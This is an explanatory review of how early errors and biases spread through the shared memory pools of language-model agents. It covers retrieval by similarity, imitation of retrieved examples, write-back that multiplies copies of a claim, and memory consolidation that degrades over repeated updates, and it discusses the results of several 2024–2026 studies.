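# Echo chambers in the shared memory of language-model agents: how early bias spreads and whether later data dilutes it

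## Shared memory pools and what an echo chamber means in them

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. It reads a request, works through it in text, often calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and returns an answer or takes an action. In the simplest design, the agent loses whatever it found out when the task ends and starts the next one from nothing. *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agent memory by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), calls this design episodic.

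To avoid that loss, developers give agents an external memory, a store outside the model that the agent can write to and search. In a shared memory pool, several agents use the same store, so one agent can draw on what another worked out earlier. A bad early answer can also spread this way. An agent may retrieve it, copy it and write the copy back, so the next agent to search the pool finds two records of the same bad answer. Researchers have borrowed the term "echo chamber" for pools where this happens. The practical questions are how fast early bias spreads through such a pool and whether better data arriving later dilutes it.

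The language model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns input text into output text, stay fixed, and only the input varies. When a prompt contains a few solved examples before the new question, a language model tends to copy their format and method, and sometimes their content. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the examples are in the prompt. An agent with external memory can therefore behave differently in June than it did in May with the same model, because the store supplied different examples. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) describes retrieval as an implicit policy because the choice of which past episodes go into the prompt changes the agent's behavior, as retraining would in other systems.

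### One pass through the loop

*INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024) includes an exchange that shows the steps. Three poetry-writing agents share one pool. One writes limericks, one writes sonnets, and one writes a classical Chinese form with five syllables per line. Each record in the pool pairs a prompt with an agent's answer. The new query is for a sonnet about a beloved whose beauty disguises their faults, starting from the image of a flaw in a rose.

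First the retriever, the component that searches the pool, has to find records that resemble this query. It compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network computes from a text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with related meanings, treated as arrows in a space of several hundred dimensions, point in similar directions. The standard measure of agreement between two such arrows a and b is their cosine similarity,

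cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is the dot product divided by the product of the lengths. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and a length of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) come out at 0.

The retriever ranks the stored records by this similarity score and returns the top k. In practice k is small. Gao and Zhang tried values up to three. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, used four records for an agent that queries hospital databases, three for one that classifies network attacks and one for an agent that plans a car's path. Each retrieved record therefore makes up a large part of the model's input. The score doesn't depend on the quality of the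 stored answer, so a wrong answer to a very similar question outranks a right answer to a less similar one.

For the sonnet query, the retriever returned a record containing a limerick about a mirror that reflects the soul, followed by a request for the legend of a clock that can stop time and an agent's one-paragraph prose answer. One sentence of the answer opens "Just like the mirror that reflects the soul". The limerick had been the example in the prompt for the clock request, and its imagery had carried over into the answer. The system had then stored the whole prompt with the answer, so the record already preserved an earlier turn of the loop.

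The system then placed this record before the sonnet query, with an instruction to answer based on the earlier question and answer. The model returned fourteen lines about roses, allure and integrity, with no mention of a mirror or a clock. Imitation is plain in the clock answer but hard to find in the sonnet, so copying is only a tendency and has to be measured.

The last step is deciding whether to store the new exchange. In Gao and Zhang's design, a scorer, itself a language model, grades the exchange from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. If the grade passes a preset admission threshold, the exchange enters the pool, where all three agents can retrieve it. Xiong and colleagues tested two other rules, one that stores everything and one that stores only answers matching a known correct answer. Under any of these rules, storing an answer that retrieved records helped to shape is called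 write-back. Through write-back, the output of one task can become an example for the next.

### What sharing adds

Even a single agent with a private memory runs this loop. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compares three ways to arrange memory in a team. In a local arrangement, each agent keeps its own store, and agents share knowledge only through the messages they exchange during a task. In a shared arrangement, every agent reads from and writes to one central store. In a hybrid arrangement, each agent's own episodes stay private, while the procedures the team has learned are pooled.

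*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, explains why designers moved towards sharing. Early teams of agents with isolated memories repeated each other's work, saw only fragments of the context and put a lot of effort into messaging each other. Shared vector stores, documents and "blackboards" (spaces where any agent can post) eased those problems but brought clutter, conflicts between agents writing at the same time, and a lack of control over who could read what.

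Sharing memory can substantially improve agents' performance. In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), agents running on 34 different models retrieved past action sequences from one repository. Plain similarity retrieval raised the average success rate from 47% to 55% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and from 18% to 20% on WebArena, which tests web navigation. These figures come from a favourable case, since the repository took in only successful attempts while it grew.

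Three of the contributing agents had written 98.6% of the ALFWorld repository, yet the other 31 supplied 31.8% of what the retriever returned. A group's share of the pool can differ from its share of what agents see by a factor of twenty or more. The biased share, meaning the fraction of records that carry some bias, has to be measured both in the whole pool and among the retrieved records, because a small biased minority can dominate the prompts for certain queries and a large one may rarely be retrieved.

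Shared stores are now used outside research. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current tools, lists LangGraph, a framework whose stores carry facts across separate conversations, and Mem0, a memory service with an "organizational" layer for context that agents and teams share. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot also has a shared memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that several agents can work on at the same time, and suggests that an organisation-wide store might be read-only while stores for individual users allow writing. This matters for echo chambers because a read-only store has no write-back. By contrast, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a later feature called "dreaming", in which a scheduled process reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes and shared team preferences, and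 revises the stored memories, with or without human review.

Sharing memory is both useful and risky because, as Ding and colleagues note, one agent may act on a fact that another wrote. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) names four ways such stores fail: information leaks to agents without permission to see it, outdated facts keep spreading, contradictory records persist side by side, and records lose the trail showing where they came from. An echo chamber is a separate problem, but losing that trail makes it much harder to notice, because ten copies of one claim then look like ten sources.

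### When a pool becomes an echo chamber

Gao and Zhang use "echo chamber" to mean "a shared memory pool dominated by biased early interactions". This definition concerns only what the pool contains. A stricter one also requires that early records shape later answers, that the system stores those answers, and that later searches return them as apparent support for the early records.

The stricter definition is more useful because it separates two kinds of pool that change differently as records are added. Suppose three quarters of a pool's seed records (the ones present before the agents start adding their own) are bad. If new answers are sound regardless, it is just a bad pool, and every new record dilutes the old ones. If new answers repeat the faults of the old records as often as those faults occur in the pool, the biased share stays at three quarters even if the pool grows a hundredfold.

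An early record spreads only if a retriever returns it, an agent imitates it, and the system writes the result back. In what Xiong and colleagues call error propagation, an agent retrieves a wrong answer, reproduces or even worsens it, and passes it on to future tasks when the new answer enters memory. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines "Memory Echo" as the extra retrieval exposure that a claim and its descendants gain without any new independent evidence. In the paper's shopping example, a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, but an old recommendation of a keto bar has multiplied through write-back, and its copies crowd out the current correction. This definition doesn't require an initial mistake, since the keto bar may have been a good answer to the original question.

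Both studies concern a single agent with its own memory. The basic mechanism also applies to a shared pool, since a retriever that ranks by similarity does so regardless of which agent wrote a record. The rates may differ, however, because agents running on different models could copy one another more or less readily than one model copies itself. More writers also create more chances both to repeat an error and to contradict it.

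Echo chambers in shared agent memory only partly resemble those on social media. Among people, an echo chamber usually involves a group that already holds a view, meets mostly agreement, and is somewhat insulated from rebuttal. Agents that share a pool need not already hold a view, and they do not seek agreement. They see a narrow range of records because a similarity search returns only a few, and a rebuttal in the same pool may rank just too low to be included. In both cases, one source can be counted several times. People who hear one rumour from five friends tend to treat it as five reports, and a model that reads three paraphrases of one record cannot tell from the text alone that they share a source.

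An echo chamber can also form without an attacker. A separate literature on memory poisoning studies outsiders who plant misleading records on purpose. Asadolahi and colleagues distinguish this from their own setting, in which the agent writes its own wrong experience into memory and retrieval later amplifies it. This report is about that internal kind of bias. Planted and self-written records behave alike once they are in the store, but an attacker can word a record so that the retriever will find it. Success rates for attacks are therefore a poor guide to how far an ordinary mistake will spread. Experiments that fill a pool with bad seed records to see whether it recovers fall between the two cases, because the experimenters plant the bias deliberately but use it to represent a poor start.

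### Low quality, error and slant

Studies of these loops use the word "bias" for quite different things. Gao and Zhang, who deliberately started one pool with mostly bad records, use it to mean low quality. Their biased records are exchanges that the scorer marked near 0 or near 50 out of 100. These records don't have to lean in a common direction, so a pool of bad answers with unrelated faults would count as biased.

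Asadolahi and colleagues instead study factual error, using records that are right or wrong by an outside standard, such as database queries that return the correct result or fail to. They use "bias" only for error in the grade attached to a record. If r is the grade that a language model assigned and U is the record's true worth, the bias is r − U, so a wrong query (U = 0) with a grade of 0.9 has a bias of 0.9. The harm comes from a wrong answer combined with a high grade.

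The remaining sense, systematic slant, is a consistent preference that need not make any single answer bad. It is the closest to everyday usage. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested two slants, one toward long answers and one toward markers of authority such as "studies show". One agent wrote four candidate answers to each question, and the system stored whichever one a slanted evaluator scored highest. A second agent then answered new questions while retrieving either from this store or from a clean one. Liu measured the distance between the two sets of scores, where zero means the slanted store made no difference.

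On DeepSeek V4-Chat, the oldest model in the comparison, the preference for length passed from one agent to the other (distance 13.18, 95% interval 9.05 to 21.10), but the preference for authority markers did not pass in any of 15 controlled runs. The large figure for authority in the paper's abstract comes from one discontinued run that Liu could not reproduce. On the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro, and in a single exploratory run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even the length preference produced a distance of zero.

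Liu calls the newer models immune, but the data don't support so strong a claim. The DeepSeek comparison used six test questions, and a distance of exactly zero is odd for free-form answers, whose lengths rarely match. The experiment also covers only one handover from writer to reader, with no write-back, so it tests whether slant can pass through a store but not whether it would build up there. Still, only one of the two slants tested in the same pipeline on the same model showed up in the output, so a result for one kind of bias may not hold for another.

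A more general reason for caution is that some faults are hard for a grader to see. A grader can recognize a clumsy limerick by reading it, but a wrong database query can look competent, so catching it requires some way to check the result. When a collection is slanted toward long answers, each of those answers may still deserve its high mark. The slant exists only in the collection, so a scorer that reads one exchange at a time cannot detect it.

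## Retrieval and imitation: how a stored exchange shapes the next answer

Language models copy the solved examples in their prompts because they learn by predicting how texts continue, and in a series of questions and answers, later answers usually look like earlier ones. Developers generally want this imitation, but the prompt doesn't indicate whether the examples were right.

The more a new task resembles the task in a retrieved record, the more the agent's output resembles the output in that record. Xiong and colleagues call this pattern experience-following. They looked for it in their hospital, driving and network-security agents, which ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The three agents produce very different kinds of output, so each needed its own pair of measures.

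For the hospital agent, input similarity was the highest cosine similarity between the new question and any retrieved one. A plagiarism detector for program code then compared the new code with the code in the closest record. For the network agent, the team averaged the relative differences between packet features and compared the answers by their embeddings. For the driving agent, input similarity fell exponentially with the distance between two descriptions of the car's state, goal and recent path, and output similarity was

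exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²),

where v₁ and v₂ are two trajectories written as lists of coordinates. Identical trajectories score 1, trajectories a distance of 1 apart score 0.37, and at a distance of 2 the score is already down to 0.02.

Xiong and colleagues then plotted running averages of the two measures against each other over one to two thousand tasks per agent. When an agent stored new records, both averages rose together. The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. Even a high coefficient would be weak evidence of a link, because any two running averages that drift upward will correlate.

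Similar questions tend to have similar correct answers, so outputs would match to some extent even if the agent ignored its memory. According to the main text, the driving agent's output measure compares its output with the retrieved trajectory, but according to the appendix, the comparison is with the correct trajectory. If the appendix is accurate, the driving curve shows rising accuracy and provides little evidence of imitation.

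Tampering with the records gives cleaner evidence. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that retrieve records of their past successful runs. They emptied the records, shuffled the steps inside them, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. Performance fell substantially on most tasks, so the agents were using the content. But agents that retrieved summaries distilled from past runs did about as well when the researchers corrupted a summary or replaced it with strings of symbols. This difference between raw records and summaries also appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and with GPT-5.2 in a team of agents that shared a memory.

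On factual questions, even the raw records made little difference. An agent answered 62 of 100 multi-step questions correctly with intact records and 63 with irrelevant ones. Agents therefore probably imitate raw exchanges, like those in Gao and Zhang's pool, more than they imitate summaries, and do so least on questions the model can already answer from training.

### Measuring inherited error

An agent that does worse with irrelevant examples depends on its examples, but it might still notice and correct a mistake in a relevant one. To measure how much error carries over, Xiong and colleagues compared the driving agent with a second version that retrieved the same record for each task, but with the stored trajectory replaced by the correct one. Because the model, the task and the choice of record were the same, any gap in success rate comes from errors in the stored trajectories, not from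 poor retrieval or a run of hard tasks.

The gap appeared immediately under every storage rule. It widened over time when the agent stored everything or when a language model chose what to store. When the agent kept only trajectories close to the correct one, it started behind its twin but caught up and overtook it after roughly 2,000 tasks.

That last result means that a correct answer is not always the best example. A successful trajectory that the model produced itself may be easier for it to imitate than the reference path. If so, the gap equals the harm from inherited errors minus the benefit of examples in the model's own style, and therefore understates the harm.

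In another run, the researchers added random noise to the trajectories in the starting memory and then kept that memory fixed. Performance dropped rapidly within 500 tasks. Since the agent stored nothing new, the drop came from imitation alone. The driving agent is an extreme case, however, because it retrieves only one record per task and so never sees a second example that might contradict a bad one. The error-free comparison also covers only this agent.

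### Correct records can mislead too

Xiong and colleagues note in the published 2026 version of their paper that some seemingly correct records are useless or even misleading as examples. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory*, using only stored answers that were correct when written. Some new queries made the same request as the stored one, while others shared much of its evidence but differed in a detail that changed the answer. The table gives accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on CounterLogic, a set of logic problems that conflict with common knowledge.

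| What the model sees besides the query | Stored answer still applies | Stored answer no longer applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Retrieved records | 93.4% | 79.4% |
| Retrieved records without their answers | 85.7% | 85.5% |

Removing the stored answers eliminated nearly all of the gain and all of the harm. The model was evidently copying the answer from the record, which helped or hurt depending on whether that answer still applied. The harm was larger on causal reasoning problems, where accuracy fell from 58.4% to 45.5%. Memory did the most damage when the query and record partly overlapped, because a record with little overlap had little influence and one with nearly complete overlap usually had the right answer.

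Partial overlap should be common in a shared pool, where an agent often retrieves what another agent wrote for a related task. *STRATA* (2026) describes a case from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. A memory system called Hermes retrieved a procedure for a goal that looked similar to the agent's but was the opposite. The agent followed the procedure exactly and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another, on a task that an agent without memory solved.

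Software agents make the same mistake in less dramatic ways. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined 115 cases in which memory led a coding agent to fail. In the most common failure, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component or at the wrong stage, in multiple cases after it had found the right files.

### How much bias it takes

None of these experiments varied the biased share of the pool, but Liu did in the experiment where one agent, steered by a slanted evaluator, fills a store that a second agent reads from. The outcome measure is the Wasserstein distance between the scores of the second agent's answers with the slanted store and with a clean one. For two sets of equal size, this is the average gap between scores when both sets are sorted from lowest to highest and paired in order. For example, scores of 10, 12 and 20 against 11, 15 and 25 have gaps of 1, 3 and 5, so the distance is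 3.

This distance is never negative, and any difference raises it, including noise or a shift toward shorter answers. A value above zero therefore needs a significance test before it counts as contagion. The 13.18 for length preference on DeepSeek V4-Chat was significant at the 1% level, but its size is hard to interpret. Liu defines the scores as lying between 0 and 1, which would cap the distance at 1. Reading it as a number of words doesn't help much either, because the slanted answers in the store averaged 298 words and the clean ones 290, and that 8-word difference would have grown to about 13 in the new answers.

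Liu then mixed slanted and clean records in different proportions:

| Slanted records in the store | Slanted records among the five retrieved | Distance for length preference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 1.2 |
| 40% | 50% | 3.8 |
| 60% | 77% | 6.1 |
| 80% | 80% | 7.9 |
| 100% | 100% | 9.7 |

The distance grows roughly in proportion to the slanted share, and Liu concludes that there is no observed safe threshold below which the slant has no effect. The evidence at the low end is weak because Liu gives no intervals for these values. At 100%, the distance is 9.7 here, 13.18 in the main experiment and 6.82 in a third part of the paper, for what looks like the same comparison. Given this much variation between runs, a distance of 1.2 could be noise. Liu's curve for authority markers peaks at 80%, but it is based on the one run that did not replicate, so it provides no evidence.

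A slanted store could affect the agent that reads it through the content of the records or through a search that favours slanted records. To isolate the effect of content, Liu had the agent draw records from the slanted store at random. To isolate the effect of the search, Liu had a language model rewrite the records to remove the slant, and the agent searched the rewritten store as usual. Liu reports that the two effects were about equal, with that of content slightly larger, although the paper's introduction states that content dominates.

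Liu also tested rewriting as a remedy. It cut the distance to a clean store by 90%, from 6.82 to 0.70. That is encouraging, but it conflicts with the split, which attributes nearly half of the 6.82 to retrieval. The retrieval part was also measured by searching the rewritten store, so the distance left after rewriting should be around 3, not 0.70. Both results can't be right unless the two procedures differed in some way that Liu doesn't describe.

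The simpler finding, that shortening the records weakens length preference, is easier to believe. When a language model merged and summarised similar records, the distance fell from 13.18 to 2.03. Summaries are shorter, so cutting the extra words removes much of the slant. But the same step raised the density of authority markers from 3.2 to 5.1 per hundred words, so summarising does not reduce every kind of slant. All of these results come from one author's work with a small set of questions.

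A moderate share of plain errors can make memory worse than having none. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports tests of six models that make decisions using retrieved examples. With 30% "confusable" noise in the pool, four of them scored 7.5 to 27.9 points lower than with no examples.

### When retrieved records disagree

If one of the retrieved records is bad and the others are sound, a lot depends on how the model settles the conflict. Suppose an agent retrieves three records, each biased with probability p independently of the others, and goes with the majority. The chance of a biased answer is then

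3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If an agent retrieves three records, each independently biased with probability p, and follows the majority, it would give a biased answer with probability about 0.10 when p = 0.2 and about 0.78 when p = 0.7. Copying one of the three at random would give a biased answer with probability p, so following the majority would make biased answers less common when p is below one half and more common when it is above. The independence assumption is generous, though, because records that match the same query also tend to resemble each other, so copies of one bad record are often retrieved together.

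Models tend to agree with the majority of the passages they are given, but it is less clear how much the passages cause that agreement. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested four models on contested yes-or-no questions, with about nine web passages per question. The models' answers matched the majority of the passages 68% to 73% of the time. But reading the passages changed Llama-3.1-70B's probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average, so in many cases it probably already favored the majority's answer.

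In Naphade's other, more telling test, every passage opposed the answer the model gave unaided. Distinct passages changed the answer in 63% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single passage did so in 70% to 77%. For the Llama model, distinct passages worked better when there were only one or two, but repetition became the more effective of the two as passages were added. Starting with one passage on each side made models less likely to change their answers and reduced repetition's advantage, though consistently so only for the Llama model.

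In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested separately how the number of sources and the number of copies of a claim affect a model's preference. They gave 13 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) two conflicting facts about a fictional person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. On average, the models preferred the agency's version. When a second social media user repeated the first user's claim in a separate table, all 13 switched to that claim, and the average preference moved by 34 points. Printing the claim once with both users' names above it moved the preference by only 6 points, while printing the claim twice under the same user's name moved the preference by 30.

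So repetition influenced the models' choices far more than independent sources did. If the result carries over to agent memory, two stored versions of one bad answer can lead an agent to choose it over a sound record, even when every record names its origin. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference. Fine-tuning worked better, and combining it with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% on a small Gemma model. The models had to choose between two answers without reasoning first, and an agent that works through a problem might weigh the records differently. However, Naphade found that asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the answers.

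Model size also seems to matter, at least when the disagreement comes from other agents in a live exchange. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) had seven peers give answers and varied how many opposed the wrong one. Models with up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 25.2% of the time when two peers opposed it and 3.5% when four did, much as if they were counting votes. Models with 27 billion parameters or more started at 7.1% and conformed less with each added dissenter.

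A user may never learn that the records disagreed. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested models on about a thousand words of text containing two conflicting answers, and they nearly always returned one and left out the other. The prompt asked for only a name, but the models also left most conflicts unmentioned without that instruction. Models can often detect a conflict when asked about it, and those in Naphade's study detected about nine in ten. They are much worse at identifying what influenced their answers. Llama-3.1-70B picked out the most influential passage in only 26% of cases.

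### What is still unclear about newer models

Both studies of conflicting passages used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show whether the number of copies still influences the strongest current models. Liu's zero distances for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that newer models are harder to influence. Liu proposes that newer models may give the task more weight than the retrieved text, spread their attention more evenly over a long prompt, or have learned in training to write answers of a consistent length. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

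The third reason would explain why the same models still depend on their records in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse when Zhao and colleagues tampered with its raw records, and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted outdated answers in the tests by Tang and colleagues. An example's length doesn't affect whether an answer is right, so a model can learn to ignore it without doing worse, whereas ignoring the content would remove the benefit of having a memory. Newer models may well have stopped copying the style of their examples while still copying the substance, but nobody has yet compared the two in one experiment.

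Newer models may also differ in how they recover. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) follows Opus 5, an Anthropic model, through a game in which a control reverses direction from one level to the next. In all three runs, the agent carried the old direction into the next level and failed at first. In two of them, it then rewrote its script to make the direction a setting it could test, and at the following reversal it found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only corrected the stored value and made the same mistake at the next reversal. The game exposed the outdated belief within moments, but an agent that answers a question from a wrong record often gets no such signal before the system stores the answer.

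## Write-back: how one early claim becomes many records and reaches other agents

An agent may retrieve a bad record repeatedly and give a bad answer each time, but unless the system writes something back, the next search still finds one bad record among the same neighbours. To separate the effects of reading and writing, Li and colleagues built MEchoBench, a benchmark that starts one agent from the same memory several times and varies what its searches write back to memory.

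### Reading compared with writing

The 190 questions in MEchoBench come from four existing question sets, most of which test memory for long histories. For each question, the researchers planted an old claim in memory, using a real answer to a different question from the same set. They added neutral records and ran three histories. In the first, the system only stored the claim. In the second, the agent also retrieved it six times. In the third, the write-back history, the system also stored a new record derived from the claim after each of the six retrievals. The researchers then added the same verified correction to every history, ran 30 more searches without writing to memory, and had the agent answer the question.

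The old claim and all the records that descend from it, by retrieval, paraphrase or summary, form a source family. Echo Density (ED) measures how much of a retrieved list one family occupies:

ED = (Σ wᵣ bᵣ sᵣ) / (Σ wᵣ)

The sums run over the ranks r = 1 to N of the list. The weight wᵣ = 1/log₂(r + 1) makes higher-ranked records count more. The term bᵣ is 1 if the record at rank r belongs to the family and 0 otherwise, and sᵣ is that record's cosine similarity to the original claim, with negative values set to 0.

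In a list of four records, the weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43, which add up to 2.56. If the original claim comes first and the other three records are unrelated, ED is 1/2.56, or 0.39. If the other three are paraphrases with a similarity of 0.9, the numerator rises to 1 + 0.9 × 1.56 = 2.41 and ED rises to 0.94.

The measured values were almost the same as in this example. The table shows them for four systems that store and search an agent's memories, with DeepSeek V4 Flash generating the answers. Six retrievals without write-back gave the same results as storing the claim once, so one column covers both.

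| Memory system | ED before correction, no write-back | ED before correction, write-back | Old answers after correction, write-back | Accuracy, no write-back | Accuracy, write-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 0.390 | 0.932 | 19.5% | 98.4% | 68.4% |
| Mem0 | 0.402 | 0.932 | 21.1% | 98.4% | 66.3% |
| CoM | 0.390 | 0.932 | 23.2% | 98.4% | 64.2% |
| LangMem | 0.390 | 0.932 | 21.1% | 98.4% | 67.4% |

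Without write-back, the agent never gave the old answer after the correction. Reading had no lasting effect here because it did not change the ranking. It could have one in a memory system that ranks often-used records higher, where a search can strengthen a record without adding a copy.

The value of 0.390 is exactly what the formula gives for an original claim at the top of a list of four, so the claim probably ranked first from the start. Write-back then put copies in the places below it that other evidence would have occupied. When the correction arrived, it had to compete with the original claim and all its copies. The agent retrieved the correction for every question without write-back, but for only about 80% of questions with it, and for 69% in CoM. About two thirds of the lost accuracy came from the agent giving the old answer. In the remaining cases it gave some other wrong or incomplete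 answer, perhaps because the copies had displaced the evidence it needed.

The agreement between the four systems is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. During the 30 later searches, A-MEM, Mem0 and LangMem had the same ED to three decimal places at every step. They evidently ranked the same records in the same way, so their scores are closer to one result than to three. The benchmark also stored a derived record after every retrieval, however the agent might have judged the claim. It therefore measures the effects of write-back but provides little evidence of how often an agent would write such a record on its own. Li and colleagues note that planted claims can't show how common such claims are in natural use.

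ED dropped from 0.93 to about 0.70 when the correction arrived, then stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 for all 30 searches. It averaged 0.19 in the histories without write-back. The echo therefore doesn't fade merely because the agent stops adding to it, but no new data arrived during those searches to dilute the old family. Li and colleagues test a remedy that allows each family only one place in the list, but it selects among stored records without adding any.

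All of this happened in one agent's private memory. If a shared pool behaves the same way, a busy team could fill a list of four with one claim and three paraphrases of it within a few tasks. This is an inference that assumes the agents copy one another as faithfully as the benchmark's derived records copied the claim.

### Errors that return through rules

Many memory systems store rules or summaries as well as past exchanges. After a task, a language model extracts them from the log of what the agent did. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can come back after someone deletes it.

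Suppose an agent in a household simulation concludes from one lucky run that mugs are usually in the fridge. On later tasks it retrieves this rule and opens the fridge first. Its logs now contain many searches that begin at the fridge, including successful ones in which the agent found the mug somewhere else. When the model reviews these logs for lessons, it may infer the fridge rule again from the agent's own behaviour, without seeing the original rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

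They split one turn of this loop into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the logs under review include one made under a faulty rule, α the chance that a rule drawn from such logs is faulty, and η the chance that the system then stores it. The chance of a complete turn is the product qαη. With q = 0.5, α = 0.4 and η = 0.9, 18% of reviews would add a faulty rule drawn from logs that include one made under an earlier faulty rule. Deleting the earlier rule doesn't lower q, because the logs made under it are still in the store.

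To see whether stored rules do harm in practice, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of building an agent's memory, using three open-weight models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on tasks it hadn't seen. The table gives the average success rate after the last round across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and includes an agent without memory for comparison.

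| What the agent keeps between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Logs of past runs and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries drawn from the logs | 49.0% |
| Both logs and rules | 49.3% |
| Logs and outcomes, with temporary guidance for each task | 59.9% |

Agents performed worse on average with both logs and rules than with logs alone, and most of the drop came from the weaker models. Llama-4-Scout solved 7.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks with both, compared with 20.0% with logs alone and 9.4% with no memory. Gemma-4-31B did better with both than with logs alone on two of the three benchmarks.

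The last row of the table is Wang and colleagues' own design, Anti-Persistence. Before each task, the system retrieves logs of similar tasks. It then either passes them to the agent as they are or has a language model turn them into guidance: action patterns from successful runs, a broader plan, or warnings based on failures. It favours the option that has worked best on similar tasks so far, with a bonus for rarely tried options and a small penalty for the extra model call. After the task, it keeps the log and the outcome but discards the guidance.

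Anti-Persistence leads plain log memory by 6.4 points, but the two differ in several ways, so the lead could come from guidance written for the task at hand. A more direct comparison keeps the same system but stores the guidance for later retrieval. This change lowered the success rate in all four settings tested. On ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below that of the agent without memory, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

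So storing the guidance does harm, and for some models the harm is large. But irrelevant or outdated rules would also lower success, even if no error passed from one rule to another. To test whether errors pass between rules, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that didn't. In most of the six settings examined, rules drawn from logs made under a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest gap was 55 percentage points. This is consistent with errors passing between rules, but task difficulty could produce the same pattern, since a rule that agents mostly retrieve for hard tasks will look harmful, and so will the rules drawn from those logs. Wang and colleagues don't report how many rules are in each group, and they say the comparison can't establish a cause.

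Anti-Persistence stops agents from reusing a stored rule, but agents can still relearn the rule from the logs. If temporary guidance sends an agent to the fridge, the log of that run stays in memory, and a later review can draw the same bad advice from it. In a shared pool, one agent's misguided run could become another agent's evidence. Wang and colleagues studied single agents and did not test this.

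### Good experience can turn into bad memory

Error reproduction starts from a faulty rule, but repeated rewriting can also spoil a memory when all of its sources are correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* when they studied consolidation, in which a language model keeps revising an agent's notes to take in new experience.

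One of their tests used 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning problems with coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any memory. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its notes after each. After ten rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the detailed results show it is the accuracy.) When the model instead wrote its notes from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19 after 50 rounds.

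A repeat on 33 puzzles gave a less dramatic result. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs and averaged 58.5% per run. With consolidated notes, it averaged 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten, and it no longer solved 13 of the puzzles in any of the ten runs. Most of the decline in average accuracy therefore came after the first round.

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the updating causes the damage by giving the model the same experience in the same order and restricting what it could do with its notes.

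| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites old notes freely | 43.2% |
| Adds new notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds new notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

These figures suggest that the influence of the old notes did more damage than rewriting in place, which the paper identifies as the most damaging single step. Forbidding rewrites gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old notes as well gained another 20. A model that reads its earlier conclusions while drawing new ones seems to carry their mistakes forward, which is a small-scale form of write-back. The two effects may interact, though, and a model can't rewrite notes it can't see, so no version of the test could separate them completely.

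More capable agents have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory and ran it with four recent models. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 78% of the test puzzles without memory, 80% at its peak and 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ended at 18%, down from 28% without memory. If each score comes from the study's usual 50 test puzzles, one puzzle is worth two points, and the GPT-5.5 peak is a gain of one puzzle. Some decline from a peak is also expected in any noisy series. The final scores with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to attribute to noise, since both are ten points lower than without memory.

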